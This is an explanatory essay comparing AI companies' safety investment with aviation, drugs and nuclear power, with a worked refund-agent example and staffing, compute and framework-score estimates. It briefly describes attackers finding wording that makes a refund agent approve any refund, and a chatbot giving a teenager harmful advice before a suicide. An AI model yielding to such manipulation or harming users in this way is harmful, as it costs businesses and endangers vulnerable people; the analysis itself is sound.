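# Risk management in AI companies: why safety investment is thin compared with established industries

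## What risk management is and what counts as safety investment

Risk management means repeatedly finding what could cause harm, judging how likely and severe that harm is, reducing the risk to an accepted level and checking the result. Airlines, nuclear plants and makers of medical devices do this under rules that regulators and engineers have refined over decades. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also do some of it, but critics say they do far too little. The columnist Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that spending on safety staff looks like "a rounding error" compared with the money that goes into making the systems more powerful.

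The same companies say openly that their products could do terrible damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed papers in October 2026 to sell its shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The explanation for why the industry still spends little on preventing such harm depends partly on what "risk" and "safety investment" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

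### Hazard, harm and two meanings of risk

The most useful vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a hazard that nobody ever comes near carries almost no risk, however severe the harm it could cause. Residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, and safety is freedom from any risk above that level. A safe product therefore still carries some risk, which is why Guide 51 recommends the term "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

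An organisation's risk tolerance is the greatest risk it says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. In some industries a regulator sets the figure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

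Risk also has a second, broader meaning. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a general guideline known as ISO 31000, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's, and the effect can be good or bad. A lawsuit and the loss of a big customer are both risks in this sense.

Anthropic's share filing shows how much the two meanings can differ. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, the company says its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to more safety incidents, intervention by regulators, a damaged reputation and a weaker business. Securities law requires such disclosures because a prospectus exists to protect investors. But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*,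 objects that the company says little about the risks to everybody else. A company can manage risk diligently in the ISO 31000 sense while barely managing it in the Guide 51 sense. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give Guide 51 priority for the most capable AI systems because its purpose is to protect people, which is also the concern behind the complaint about thin safety investment.

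### The cycle

Risk management starts with an organisation deciding what the product is for, where its boundaries lie and how much risk is acceptable. The organisation then identifies hazards by asking who will use the product and how they will predictably misuse it. It analyses each hazard by estimating its likelihood and severity, and evaluates the result by comparing it with the acceptable level of risk. If the risk is too high, the organisation treats the risk and estimates it again, because a fix can create a new hazard. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use, and governance determines who may make these decisions and who checks them.

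ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks risk treatments, with design changes that remove or reduce the hazard first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to the user last. Design comes first because experience has shown that design features tend to keep working, while guards break or people bypass them, and users do not always follow instructions. ISO 31000 defines treatment more loosely. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, it allows transferring a risk to someone else or simply accepting it, neither of which prevents harm.

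Campos and colleagues adapt the cycle to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The four parts of their framework are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The second part is difficult because developers cannot directly measure the yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe, so they translate the risk tolerance into two kinds of indicator that developers can measure. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often people manage to trick the model into ignoring its limits. Each threshold for a risk indicator is paired with a minimum for a control indicator. In their hypothetical example, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs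 a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. A developer that cannot reach the required level of control would have to stop development until it can.

They borrow their governance structure from banks and listed companies. Every risk has a named owner. A chief risk officer challenges the owners but doesn't make risk decisions, the board supervises both, and auditors are independent of all of them.

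How well this would work for AI is uncertain. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that particular thresholds keep risk under the tolerance, because researchers know too little about how test scores translate into real-world harm. They also reported in 2025 that no AI developer explicitly stated a tolerance in this form. A developer's choice of safeguards still implies a tolerance, but outsiders can hardly work out what it is.

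### A refund agent, worked through

An invented case makes the steps concrete. All the figures in it are made up.

An online retailer gets 200,000 refund requests a year and hands the decisions to an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as writing text. In everyday use, the agent can pay a refund that the shopper is not owed, which costs the retailer money, or refuse one that the shopper is owed, which costs the shopper money. The retailer tests the agent on old cases and finds that it gets 2% wrong, with an average loss of $60 per error. The expected loss is 200,000 × 0.02 × $60, or $240,000 a year. The agent fails the test because this is four times the $60,000 that the retailer will tolerate.

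The agent's design already limits the risk, since the agent can refund only the card that paid and never more than the price. As a further safeguard, the retailer adds software that holds the 20,000 most doubtful requests for a clerk to review. Together, the software and the clerk stop 80% of the errors, which leaves 800 errors a year and a residual risk of $48,000, within the tolerance. The clerk's review costs $3 a request, or $60,000 in total.

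In general the retailer needs

N × e × (1 − c) × L ≤ T

where N is the number of requests, e the error rate, c the share of errors that the check catches, L the loss per error and T the tolerance. With the figures above, e × (1 − c) must not exceed 0.5%. An agent that errs 2% of the time needs a check that catches at least 75% of the errors, and at 3% the check must catch 83%. An agent that errs only 0.5% of the time needs no check. This is the pairing that Campos and colleagues propose, with e as the risk indicator and c as the control indicator. Once the retailer fixes the tolerance and one of the two, the other follows.

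Now suppose the company that makes the underlying model updates it in March and the error rate rises to 3%. The retailer has changed nothing, but its residual risk is now $72,000, which is over the limit. The retailer will find out only if someone is still sampling decisions.

A rarer hazard is that someone may discover a form of words that gets any refund approved, and post it online. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) observes that deliberate attacks of this kind are common in AI but absent from many older risk disciplines, which deal with accidents or the weather. If the chance is 2% a year and the loss is $1 million, the average loss is $20,000 a year, which looks harmless even though one bad week could cost $1 million. So the retailer needs a second tolerance, perhaps no more than a 1% yearly chance of losing over $250,000 in one incident.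 A cap of $40,000 on each day's refunds, set in the payment system where the agent cannot change it, would meet that tolerance, because the loss cannot exceed $80,000 if staff notice the attack within two days.

It also matters whose losses are counted. Suppose a quarter of the everyday errors are wrongful refusals, which cost shoppers money rather than the retailer. A retailer that counts only its own losses starts from $180,000, and a check that catches two thirds of the errors brings that down to its $60,000 tolerance. The full residual risk is then $80,000, because shoppers still lose $20,000. The retailer isn't reckless, but it buys a weaker check than it would if it counted everyone's losses.

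### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and calendar time that a company spends mainly to prevent or limit harm. Both the clerk and a month's delay for testing count. The main difficulty is judging whether a company spends something "mainly" for that purpose. If the retailer switched to a model that made half as many mistakes, harm would halve, but the retailer would probably have wanted that model anyway.

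It is often hard to tell which of a frontier developer's spending counts as safety investment. Alignment research, the effort to make models do what their developers and users intend, also produces models that follow instructions well, which customers pay for. Security against model theft keeps the model away from criminals and also protects the company's most valuable property. A test of hacking or coding skill can reveal a danger, and the company can also use the results in its advertising. Compliance work sometimes makes a company run checks it would otherwise have skipped, but sometimes it produces only paperwork.

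Some researchers want a stricter rule for what counts as safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes that safety research should improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and that researchers should measure a method's effect on general capability before calling it a safety advance. *Safetywashing* (2024) applies similar thinking to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. When scores on a safety benchmark rise and fall with general capability, a company can present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. Work may also be labeled safety research merely because a safety team did it.

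The rule excludes some spending that protects people. An airline that buys more reliable engines to save fuel protects its passengers just as well as one that buys them for safety, but a narrow count would leave those engines out. The broad count is the right one for measuring how much harm people suffer. But the question here is whether AI companies pay for safety beyond what their customers would pay for anyway, and the narrow count comes closer to measuring that.

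Published figures have the same problem. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Outsiders cannot judge that number without knowing which jobs the company counted as safety. The company also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the share does not measure the whole effort, according to the Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Counting publications does not solve the problem either. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses that method and describes the link between the count and what it is meant to measure as dubious.

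### From frontier developer to client

The refund agent would normally involve several companies. A frontier developer trains the model. A software firm pays for access to it, connects it to a payment system and sells the result to the retailer. The retailer is a client of the software firm, which is itself a client of the developer. A client is a business or public body that pays an AI supplier for a system or service. The retailer is also a deployer, an organisation that puts an AI model or product to use. Shoppers are at the end of the supply chain and have no say in any of these contracts.

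No single party can manage the whole risk. Only the developer can retrain the model, but it does not know what a wrong refund costs. The retailer knows the cost but cannot see why the model behaves as it does. The software firm is best placed to build in the daily cap, but may not do so unless the retailer asks. ISO/IEC tell drafters of standards that the critical issue is deciding who does the risk assessment as a product moves down the supply chain. The hazards also differ along the chain, since the developer has to consider cyberattacks and weapons while the retailer has to consider refunds. A company at one end may invest heavily in safety while a company at the other does almost nothing.

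### Explanations for thin investment

The most familiar explanation is competition, because a company that slows down for safety may lose ground to rivals that do not. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has revised its policy so that it no longer holds back alone from developing a model merely because it does not yet know how to make it safe. A related explanation is externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than the buyer and seller, such as the shoppers' $20,000. Neither the buyer nor the seller has much reason to prevent them. Time-to-market pressure arises inside the firm, when managers fix a release date and the remaining checks have to fit in before it. Hype, meaning public claims that go beyond the evidence and draw money or attention to a technology, may shift funds towards capability and persuade buyers that a product is ready when it is not. Clients may also never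 ask their suppliers for safety, or may be unable to tell whether they got it.

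## How much AI companies invest in safety, and how it compares

All of these explanations assume that AI companies invest little in safety, which nobody has measured directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about a hundred experts wrote for some thirty governments, found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. The evidence since then is piecemeal and includes a columnist's headcount, one developer's estimate of how it used its computing power, a tally of publications, and two large assessments that score companies' practices. Nearly all of it concerns frontier developers, so it reveals little about the software firms and retailers further down the supply chain.

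### Money

The most natural measure would be dollars spent on safety, but developers don't have to disclose that figure. American accounting rules require listed companies to report their research and development spending, but not how much of it went to safety.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gave outsiders a rare look at a frontier developer's finances. On the cover, the company describes itself as a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. This duty does not set a minimum budget for safety.

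*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main takeaways from the filing. Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. None of the ten takeaways mentions a safety budget. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If that is right, a prospectus is a poor guide to safety spending even where it mentions the subject, because companies have a reason to play down spending that investors may see as money lost.

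Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives a reason why safety spending is hard to separate out. It groups safety research with biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, and says the company keeps all three in-house because they have both a public benefit and a for-profit value. The same announcement set up a fund that will receive 5% of Anthropic's shares, subject to stockholder approval, and possibly more as the company grows. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people, so it could spend an enormous sum without making any model safer.

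Other spending is harder to classify. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. This counts as safety investment if the term covers all spending on AI's harms, including job loss, but not if it covers only spending that makes the product itself safer. The total reported for a company could therefore vary widely with the definition used.

The foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) cites examples such as the more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found in widely used software with the help of its model Claude. Fixing those flaws protects many people, but it is also work that customers might pay for. Chakravorti criticizes the company's public-benefit disclosures for describing effort rather than results. Effort would be the right thing to disclose for measuring investment, provided the company also stated how much it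 spent.

### Staff

The best-known estimate of AI companies' investment in safety is a headcount from a March 2026 column by Olson, who wrote that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned commentary on the column, reports that Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Together the four companies employed more than 11,000 people, so safety staff made up about 3.4%.

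Mentat also points out weaknesses in the figure. Olson did not disclose a counting method or define a safety role. A count could include or exclude alignment researchers, people who attack the company's own models to find weaknesses, people who police misuse, and policy staff. The companies also vary widely around the average, from about 200 people at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. If those two numbers come from the same count, only about 170 people are left for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. That seems low for two companies that publish so much safety research, and suggests either a narrow definition or figures from different sources.

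A second estimate shows how much the definition matters. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the whole field, including universities and nonprofits, had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research. The paper estimates the size of company teams from their published research agendas and output, and includes only teams working full-time on technical safety, which gives 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. The two estimates for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13, and hiring between 2025 and March 2026 can explain only a small part of that.

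The 3.4% figure could therefore be badly off, but even if Olson missed two safety workers for every one counted, the share would be only about 10%.

Salaries give a rough idea of safety spending. According to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), OpenAI advertised for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at $295,000 to $445,000 a year. If all 373 people earned that, their base pay would total $110 million to $166 million a year. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so a year's safety payroll at all four companies would be at most 1% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. The estimate excludes computing power and company shares, which may be a large part of the pay, but even a total several times higher would be small compared with that revenue.

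Axios reported in July 2026 that AI developers were trying to strengthen their safety teams as their models became more powerful. But they were also hiring for other roles. According to Mentat, news came out three days after Olson's column that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce within the year. Its safety staff would also have to nearly double to remain the same share of the workforce.

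Job advertisements show where the companies most want to grow. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, categorized the open roles at the leading developers in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research of every kind made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, including roughly 50 in research and nearly 200 in sales. Denain and Hutcheson have no separate category for safety, but even if every research opening at OpenAI had been a safety job, sales openings would have outnumbered safety openings four to one. They also warn that job advertisements are not a certain guide to a company's current staff.

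These headcounts probably also leave out some people who work on safety, such as engineers who spend one day a week making a product harder to misuse and outside testers on contract.

### Computing power

As AI systems do more of the research themselves, computing power becomes a better guide to effort than the number of staff. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer allocates its computing power. It also published its own figures. According to EconoTimes, the 6% estimate for safety covers July 13 to 20, 2026, and AI-led research took about 12% in the same week.

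The 6% is a share of the computing power for AI research and development, which excludes the power used to serve customers. It presumably also excludes the filters that screen customers' requests while the product is running, although they are a safeguard and cost money every day. The figure also covers only one week, which is a short sample. If a company uses 6 units out of 100 for safety and then starts a training run that needs another 50, the share drops to 4% even though safety still gets 6 units.

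Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access to internal data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures like these, among other things. If that happens, they could check which jobs the company counts as safety, which is the main check missing from the 6% figure.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a much larger share. It announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The pledge was smaller than it sounded because the amount was fixed. If OpenAI's total computing power grew fivefold, that amount would be 4% of the new total, even if the team used it all at once instead of spreading it out.

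In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Outsiders could not have noticed this earlier, because OpenAI published neither its total computing power nor the team's share.

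### Publications

Outsiders can count published research without a company's help. An independent analyst did this for three developers, using 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which only starts in 2023. The analyst had a language model estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analyst then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve to each company's share of safety work over time.

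The safety share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI, and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. This surprised the analyst because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. But the companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly overlapped, so the data hardly support ranking them.

Readers found more serious problems. The analyst had left out a separate Anthropic website where much of the company's alignment research appears, which understated Anthropic's safety share. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science research, which lowers its safety share but isn't evidence of how it treats its main AI models. All three companies also keep most of their research on improving frontier models secret, which inflates their safety shares. For example, suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects. If it publishes all of the safety projects but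 only 10 of the others, safety makes up half of its publications but only 10% of its projects.

Counting publications also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year's work by twenty people. Publications are good evidence that a company does some safety research, and other researchers can build on them, but they are nearly useless for measuring how the company divides its money.

### Written safety frameworks

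Companies can also be compared by whether they have adopted the practices that risk management calls for. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve frameworks published at the time against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. It gives a supporting quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

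The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve. If *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, with the weights adding up to 1, and *sᵢⱼ* is company *j*'s score on it, then

company *j*'s score = Σᵢ *wᵢsᵢⱼ*

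peer ceiling = Σᵢ *wᵢ* maxⱼ *sᵢⱼ*

The ceiling was 54%, three times the median. Each part of it comes from something that at least one company has already put in writing, so the companies can't easily argue that it is impossible. The gap differs by subject:

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
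| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Gaps in scientific knowledge could explain some of the low scores in these rows, but not those for governance. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, which could explain why even the best companies score poorly on risk analysis. Appointing a senior executive for risk requires no scientific discovery, yet the median score for having one was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

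The frameworks are also vague about the steps that would cost companies the most. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. Most score near zero on looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Several judge their risks relative to their competitors' risks, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy.

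There are reasons to be cautious about the 18% score. Most of the scorers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and three of them, Campos, Murray and Papadatos, had helped write the framework behind the criteria. A company with a different but sensible approach could therefore lose points. Stelling and colleagues list subjective judgment as a limitation and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They didn't score an airline or a reactor operator, so the study has no comparable figure for aviation or nuclear power.

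The scores measure how far outsiders could hold a company to its written commitments, not what it spends or does on safety. A company can promise a risk officer while spending almost nothing, and it can do thorough tests that it never promised. The frameworks are weak by this measure, and a company under pressure could cut its safety work sharply without contradicting them.

### The AI Safety Index

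The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it into 37 indicators. These include models' results on publicly available safety benchmarks, whether companies let outsiders test a model before release, and how they protect whistleblowers. Five companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven experts then graded each company in six domains against absolute standards, weighting the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

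Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where a B is 3.0. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which fits the report of two or three safety staff there.

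The domain grades are more informative than the average. Anthropic earned a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers a company's plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control. OpenAI also got a D+, the highest grade in that domain, and six of the nine companies failed. Publishing information is cheap compared with research and testing, so a company can raise its overall grade considerably without spending much. The panel also criticized the largest developers for backing away from earlier commitments, including pledges to pause.

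Assessments of AI companies need to consider conduct separately from published documents. Alibaba Cloud, for example, had published no safety framework, but its models did better on safety benchmarks than the panel expected.

The scorers have their own views. The panel includes respected researchers, such as Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, but also people who run advocacy organisations. On one indicator, companies get credit for endorsing a statement that the Future of Life Institute itself organised in October 2025 against building superintelligence. A company that disagrees with that policy scores lower on this indicator even if it tests its products carefully. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed that Anthropic deserved a C+ or split between B and D.

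The two sets of scores support each other less than they seem to. The index's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as the four parts of the framework behind the SaferAI scores, so both judge safety frameworks by much the same criteria. The weaknesses the index finds in other areas, such as whistleblower protection and current harms, are more informative because those findings rely on different evidence.

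### Figures from established industries

Checking whether AI companies invest less in safety than older industries requires figures from those industries, and good ones are scarce. The closest come from pharmaceuticals. In *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) used confidential data from ten drug companies to estimate the cost of bringing a new drug to market. The companies spent an average of $1,395 million per approved drug, including the cost of drugs that failed. Human trials accounted for $965 million of that, or 69%.

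If all trials count as safety investment, AI companies look dreadful by comparison. But most of the money goes into finding out whether the drug works, which a company needs to show before anyone will buy it. Phase I trials are the ones mainly about safety. They are small early studies that test whether people tolerate the drug, and they cost an average of $25.3 million each. Only about 11.8% of the drugs that enter them eventually win approval, so the Phase I bill per approved drug is

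$25.3 million ÷ 0.118 ≈ $214 million

or about 15% of the total. This is a low estimate, because later trials also record side effects and animal studies look for toxicity before any person takes the drug. The safety share of drug development therefore lies somewhere between 15% and 69%, depending on how strictly one counts.

Even the low end is more than twice Anthropic's 6%. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures spending over a drug's whole development and the other measures computing power in one week. A fair comparison would need the share of a model's total development cost that went into testing it and fixing what the tests found, which frontier developers don't publish.

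Computer security provides another benchmark. An annual survey of security chiefs by the research firm IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search found in 2025 that security took roughly 11% of companies' IT budgets. This figure is not directly comparable with the 3.4% of staff, because an IT budget is only a small part of what most companies spend. A bank that buys better security also mostly protects itself and its customers, while much of the concern about frontier models is about people who are not the developer's customers. The figure would be a fair benchmark for one part of safety investment, the protection of models against theft.

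No accepted figure exists for the share of cost that goes to safety in aircraft or nuclear power. Boeing reports its research and development spending by line of business, with no separate entry for certification. Even a certification budget would leave out most of what keeps passengers alive, such as a second engine that can fly the plane alone, because that is part of the price of every aircraft. A reactor's containment building and backup generators are likewise part of its construction cost. Engineers in these industries have built safety into the product so thoroughly that its cost is hard to separate from the rest. An AI company could in principle do the same, and its safety team could then be small because other teams were doing much of the safety work.

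That reading is hard to accept for today's frontier developers, given their framework scores. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve AI companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. An aircraft maker, by contrast, must show that its design meets the regulator's limit on catastrophic failures before it can sell the plane.

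## Why established industries pay for safety, and whether the comparison is fair

Safety was once largely up to airlines, drug companies and nuclear operators themselves. Much of what they spend on it today goes back to a particular accident or law. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk, companies must show that their products meet it, and outsiders inspect them, while AI companies mostly govern themselves.

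### Permission before use

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937 the chief chemist of the Massengill company in Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a toxic relative of antifreeze. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company's laboratory approved the mixture's appearance, taste and fragrance, and the company shipped 240 gallons. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not punish the company for selling an unsafe drug. It could seize the remaining bottles only because they were labeled "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing ethanol.

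A bill to strengthen the law had been stalled in Congress for five years. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, credits the public outcry with getting it passed. The resulting Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 requires a manufacturer to prove to the FDA that a new drug is safe before selling it. This ties safety spending directly to revenue, because a company that skips the toxicity studies can't sell the drug.

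Aviation got its permission system earlier, and the industry asked for it. Fatal accidents were routine in the early 1920s, when pilots navigated by flying low along roads and railways. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Brief History* says industry leaders believed the airplane could not reach its commercial potential unless the government improved safety. At their urging, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. Airlines have needed licensed crews and certified aircraft ever since.

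The FAA also relies on the industry's own engineers. It lets designated employees of manufacturers such as Boeing approve technical data on its behalf. This gives the agency expertise it would struggle to hire, but it works only if those engineers can resist commercial pressure. Boeing's 737 MAX later raised doubts about whether they could.

### Accident investigation and shared incident data

Certification can only cover dangers that engineers know about. They learn about many of the others from crashes and near misses. The 1926 act required the Commerce Department to investigate accidents, but the department also certified the aircraft, so it was partly investigating its own work. A crash in 1931 killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, and another in 1935 killed a US senator. Congress then passed the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which created a separate Air Safety Board to investigate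 accidents and recommend ways to prevent them. Two years later President Roosevelt gave the job to a board that also wrote safety rules. In 1967 the job passed to the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress made fully independent in 1974.

The investigators publish findings and recommendations but cannot ground an aircraft themselves. The FAA can turn these into airworthiness directives, which are orders to inspect or repair every aircraft of a certain type. An airline may not fly a plane that does not comply, so a crash at one airline can force all the others that fly the same model to spend money.

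An industry can learn from near misses what it would otherwise learn from fatal accidents, but only if companies share them. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation generally avoid a penalty, so they have little to lose by reporting it.

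### Inspection by other operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Operators around the world created a counterpart after the Chernobyl disaster (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, 2026).

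The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry. When the commission reported in 2011, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities, spent five or six weeks on each inspection. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president privately revealed all the grades to the utilities' chief executives. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown.

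Besides creating peer pressure, the grades affect insurance costs, as insurers charge highly rated plants less. INPO also tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems. In the 1980s, INPO's inspectors repeatedly reported trouble at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where employees were sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

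Utilities accept this intrusion because an accident at one plant hurts them all. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) reports 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new license after Three Mile Island, although rising construction costs also discouraged building. Inspection may also save money. Wallace, a former nuclear executive, reports that automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical plant fell from seven a year in the 1980s to none, while output rose from 63% of the plant's maximum to 91%. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, less than $1 million per reactor, though plants also had to pay for the improvements it recommended.

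But membership is voluntary, and the newest companies are hesitating to join. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Many of the new reactor companies have founders from Silicon Valley, and a former NRC official told Camacho that such businesses question anything that doesn't directly contribute to their bottom line. Unlike these newcomers, INPO's founders had just seen an accident threaten their whole industry.

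### The argument from comparison

People who want AI companies to spend more on safety often point to these industries. Set out in full, their argument is:

1. AI's hazards are about as grave as those of aviation, nuclear power or medicines.
2. Permission before use, accident investigation and inspection by other operators reduced harm in those industries.
3. The same mechanisms would work for AI.

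Therefore AI companies should accept these mechanisms and pay what they cost.

The severity of the hazards depends on the product. The retailer's refund agent can lose money and treat shoppers unfairly, but nobody would regulate it like a nuclear reactor. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) considers nuclear power the most direct parallel for frontier models, because the damage could exceed what any industry could pay. The paper acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear one.

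Some researchers, including Kroll, Smart and colleagues in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), think the focus on catastrophe is a mistake and want AI safety to deal with harms from systems already in use. These harms can also be severe. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. About a hundred deaths were enough to bring in drug approval, so a product doesn't have to threaten humanity to justify a permission system. A company that warns its investors about existential risks, as Anthropic does, also can't easily argue that its hazards are minor.

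The evidence that the mechanisms reduced harm is good but not conclusive. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold. Accidents per flight therefore fell by a factor of roughly 30 to 60. Better engines and radar account for some of that drop, but nobody can say how much.

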